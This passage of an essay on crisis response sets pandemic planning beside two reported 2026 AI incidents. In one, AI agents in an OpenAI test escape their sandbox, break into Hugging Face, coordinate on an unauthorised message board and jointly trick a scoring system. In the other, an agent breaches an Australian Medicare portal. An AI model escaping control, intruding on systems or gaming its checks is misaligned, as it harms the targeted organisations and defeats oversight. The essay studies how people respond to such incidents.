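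Some of the same ideas came up in Britain in February 2016, when health officials held Exercise Alice, a simulation of MERS cases in England. Participants asked for a briefing on South Korea's outbreak and a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. So Britain's problem was partly a lack of foresight, but mainly that nobody turned the findings into a working system.

This comparison can't show how many deaths the preparations prevented, because the two countries also differed in mask-wearing, borders and public trust, which was itself associated with infections in the 177-country Lancet study. Korea was also lucky that MERS turned out to be good practice for COVID-19. If the next pandemic had been influenza, Britain's antiviral drugs might have been the most useful preparation instead of the least, though Korea's tracing law would still have helped.

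### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best-documented AI incident so far. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Agents running on the models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the tests. Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published that August, and the rest come from Hugging Face.

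| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff trace the activity to a test, and on-call responders advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert. Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline the same day |
| 7 July | The tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
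| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an autonomous AI system |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI took 23 days after its first alert to understand what the alerts meant. It then told the victim the same day and the public a day later.

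Hugging Face's detection worked as planned. Its system for spotting unusual activity flagged the intrusion, according to SecurityBrief UK, and the company then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the attacking agents' last action to 13 July, after the security team had cut their access. Hugging Face therefore stopped the attack seven days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be involved.

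Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked the requests because they looked like an attacker's, according to Noqta (2026). Staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. If that account is right, other responders could learn from it by checking before an attack whether their AI tools will handle malicious code.

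OpenAI's monitoring also worked, raising three alerts, but the response was weak. On 5 July OpenAI treated the takeover as a security breach, closed the holes it found and restarted the tests two days later. This fixed the server, but the agents had also been using it to pass messages to one another, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how much that mattered. The hospital staff whom Wears and Webb studied similarly tended to explain a strange failure in local, technical terms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as one in which OpenAI missed warning signs or failed to act on them.

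OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is now adding triggers graded by severity, a list of teams that must take part, and clear rules on who can decide to pause a test, isolate a system or notify a victim. These additions show roughly where the plan was thin. OpenAI is also building a tool to halt tests across the whole company. It explains that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. A responder on 27 June therefore had an alert, a plan and a phone, but no rule for when an odd test must stop.

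OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This moves the burden of proof to those who want to keep going, whereas on 27 June the test continued unless somebody had a reason to stop it.

OpenAI also says that its new monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but engineers expanded the monitoring after studying this incident. This is like scoring preparations on the scenarios used to choose them, and the next incident will be a fairer test.

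It took evidence from both companies to identify whose agents had attacked. Hugging Face had found an OpenAI server name in its records, and OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files the agents left behind. Neither company could see the whole event, which is one of the reasons Gomez and colleagues give for coordinated responses. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. The companies connected the evidence three days later, when OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face about the credentials. OpenAI's account does not mention a standing arrangement for comparing evidence.

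### An investigation with set dates

OpenAI brought in outside investigators during the response. On 29 July it announced that METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). The two groups published their findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had made the connection. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

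*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used the unauthorised message board and spent days on joint efforts to trick the scoring system. A log of security alerts would show little of this. Cotra, a specialist and one of the investigators, found it unexpected and called it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

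Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the earlier alerts of 27 June and 5 July, as well as the later alert of 19 July and the shutdown. The outside evidence is therefore strongest on what the agents did, while the account of how people responded comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

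METR has since asked AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and study the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies could agree on the terms of access now, before an incident gives them a reason to withhold information.

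### The Medicare portal

The second incident was much less damaging and took much longer to come to light. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It copied internal files and health statistics that weren't public, but the government believes it reached no personal data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

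The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated it to 18 June. Time zones may explain the difference. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public.

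Staff at the agency read that inbox once a day, and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The next two days were a weekend, and they confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 54 |
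| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 |

The company's two stages took 83 of the 92 days, so even a perfect government channel would have shortened the total by only nine days, or about a tenth. The Australian government controlled those nine days, and they would matter much more in a fast crisis.

The inbox worked at the speed it was designed for, which suits researchers who find a flaw and can wait a day for an answer. Australia also had an AI Safety Institute, a cyber coordinator and a 24-hour cyber operations centre at Services Australia, but no route connected them to the address OpenAI chose. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety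 standards and criminal penalties*. A meeting between leaders does not replace a phone number that the security team knows to call.

No Australian law required the company to report the incident. According to HeadTopics, the agent had broken no current law, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies still decide whether to disclose such incidents.

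The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November. They include compulsory reporting within a set time, independent tests of models, a new regulator and possibly a new criminal offence. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, as American pilots do. The reporting deadline and the definition of a model acting out of control are not settled, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The government expects to bring in legislation in 2027.

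OpenAI told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said that the company now watches models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That is an improvement on 83 days, but it is a single case that the company chose to describe. Kwon also supported compulsory disclosure.

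Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. A company that searches more thoroughly tends to find more incidents, so counting disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare companies.

### How much the cases can prove

Hindsight distorts audits of this kind. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical episode ended rate that ending as more likely than people who don't. The alert of 27 June looks obvious now, but to judge the response fairly, an auditor would need to know how many similar alerts staff had investigated that year and rightly let pass. The on-call advice was a bad mistake if there were three, but an understandable one if there were 500, because a rule that stopped the test each time would have disrupted testing too much.

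Documents written before a crisis help show what planners could have foreseen. Exercise Alice is good evidence against British planners because its participants raised quarantine and contact tracing four years before COVID-19. The doubts about putting New York's emergency operations centre in 7 World Trade Center are also good evidence because people raised them before the September 11 attacks. A warning that appears only in interviews after the event is weaker evidence, since witnesses tend to remember having worried whether or not they did.

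There are also very few cases. Even if trained staff were useful in only 37% of crises, they would prove useful in three out of three about one time in twenty (0.37³). The sample is also biased towards crises that people survived. In both AI incidents, OpenAI was able to stop the agents, and none of them resisted being switched off for long.

Most of the evidence also comes from organisations whose own reputations are at stake. OpenAI wrote the main account of its own failure, Hugging Face assessed its own defence, and governments choose what to present. Britain's Inquiry could compel witnesses, which makes its evidence better, but its first report appeared more than four years after the pandemic reached Britain. AI companies will have replaced their models several times in a period that long. Some events are too recent to audit. In late November, an attack locked benefit claimants out of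 the Department for Work and Pensions' online systems. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI had enabled the attack and ordered an urgent investigation, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026).

Plans that work so well that no crisis follows are the hardest to see. Suppose AI systems escape a company's control ten times, and its plan ends nine of the escapes within an hour. Only the tenth becomes a crisis, so an inquiry that studied only crises would find that the plan failed every time. It is also possible to credit a plan with averting a threat that was never serious. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software before the year 2000, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the threat was exaggerated.

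Auditing near misses would reduce this problem. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and many of them probably ended without harm to anyone outside. A company could also draw 20 closed alerts at random each quarter, including those its staff were right to ignore, and sort what the staff used into the same four groups.
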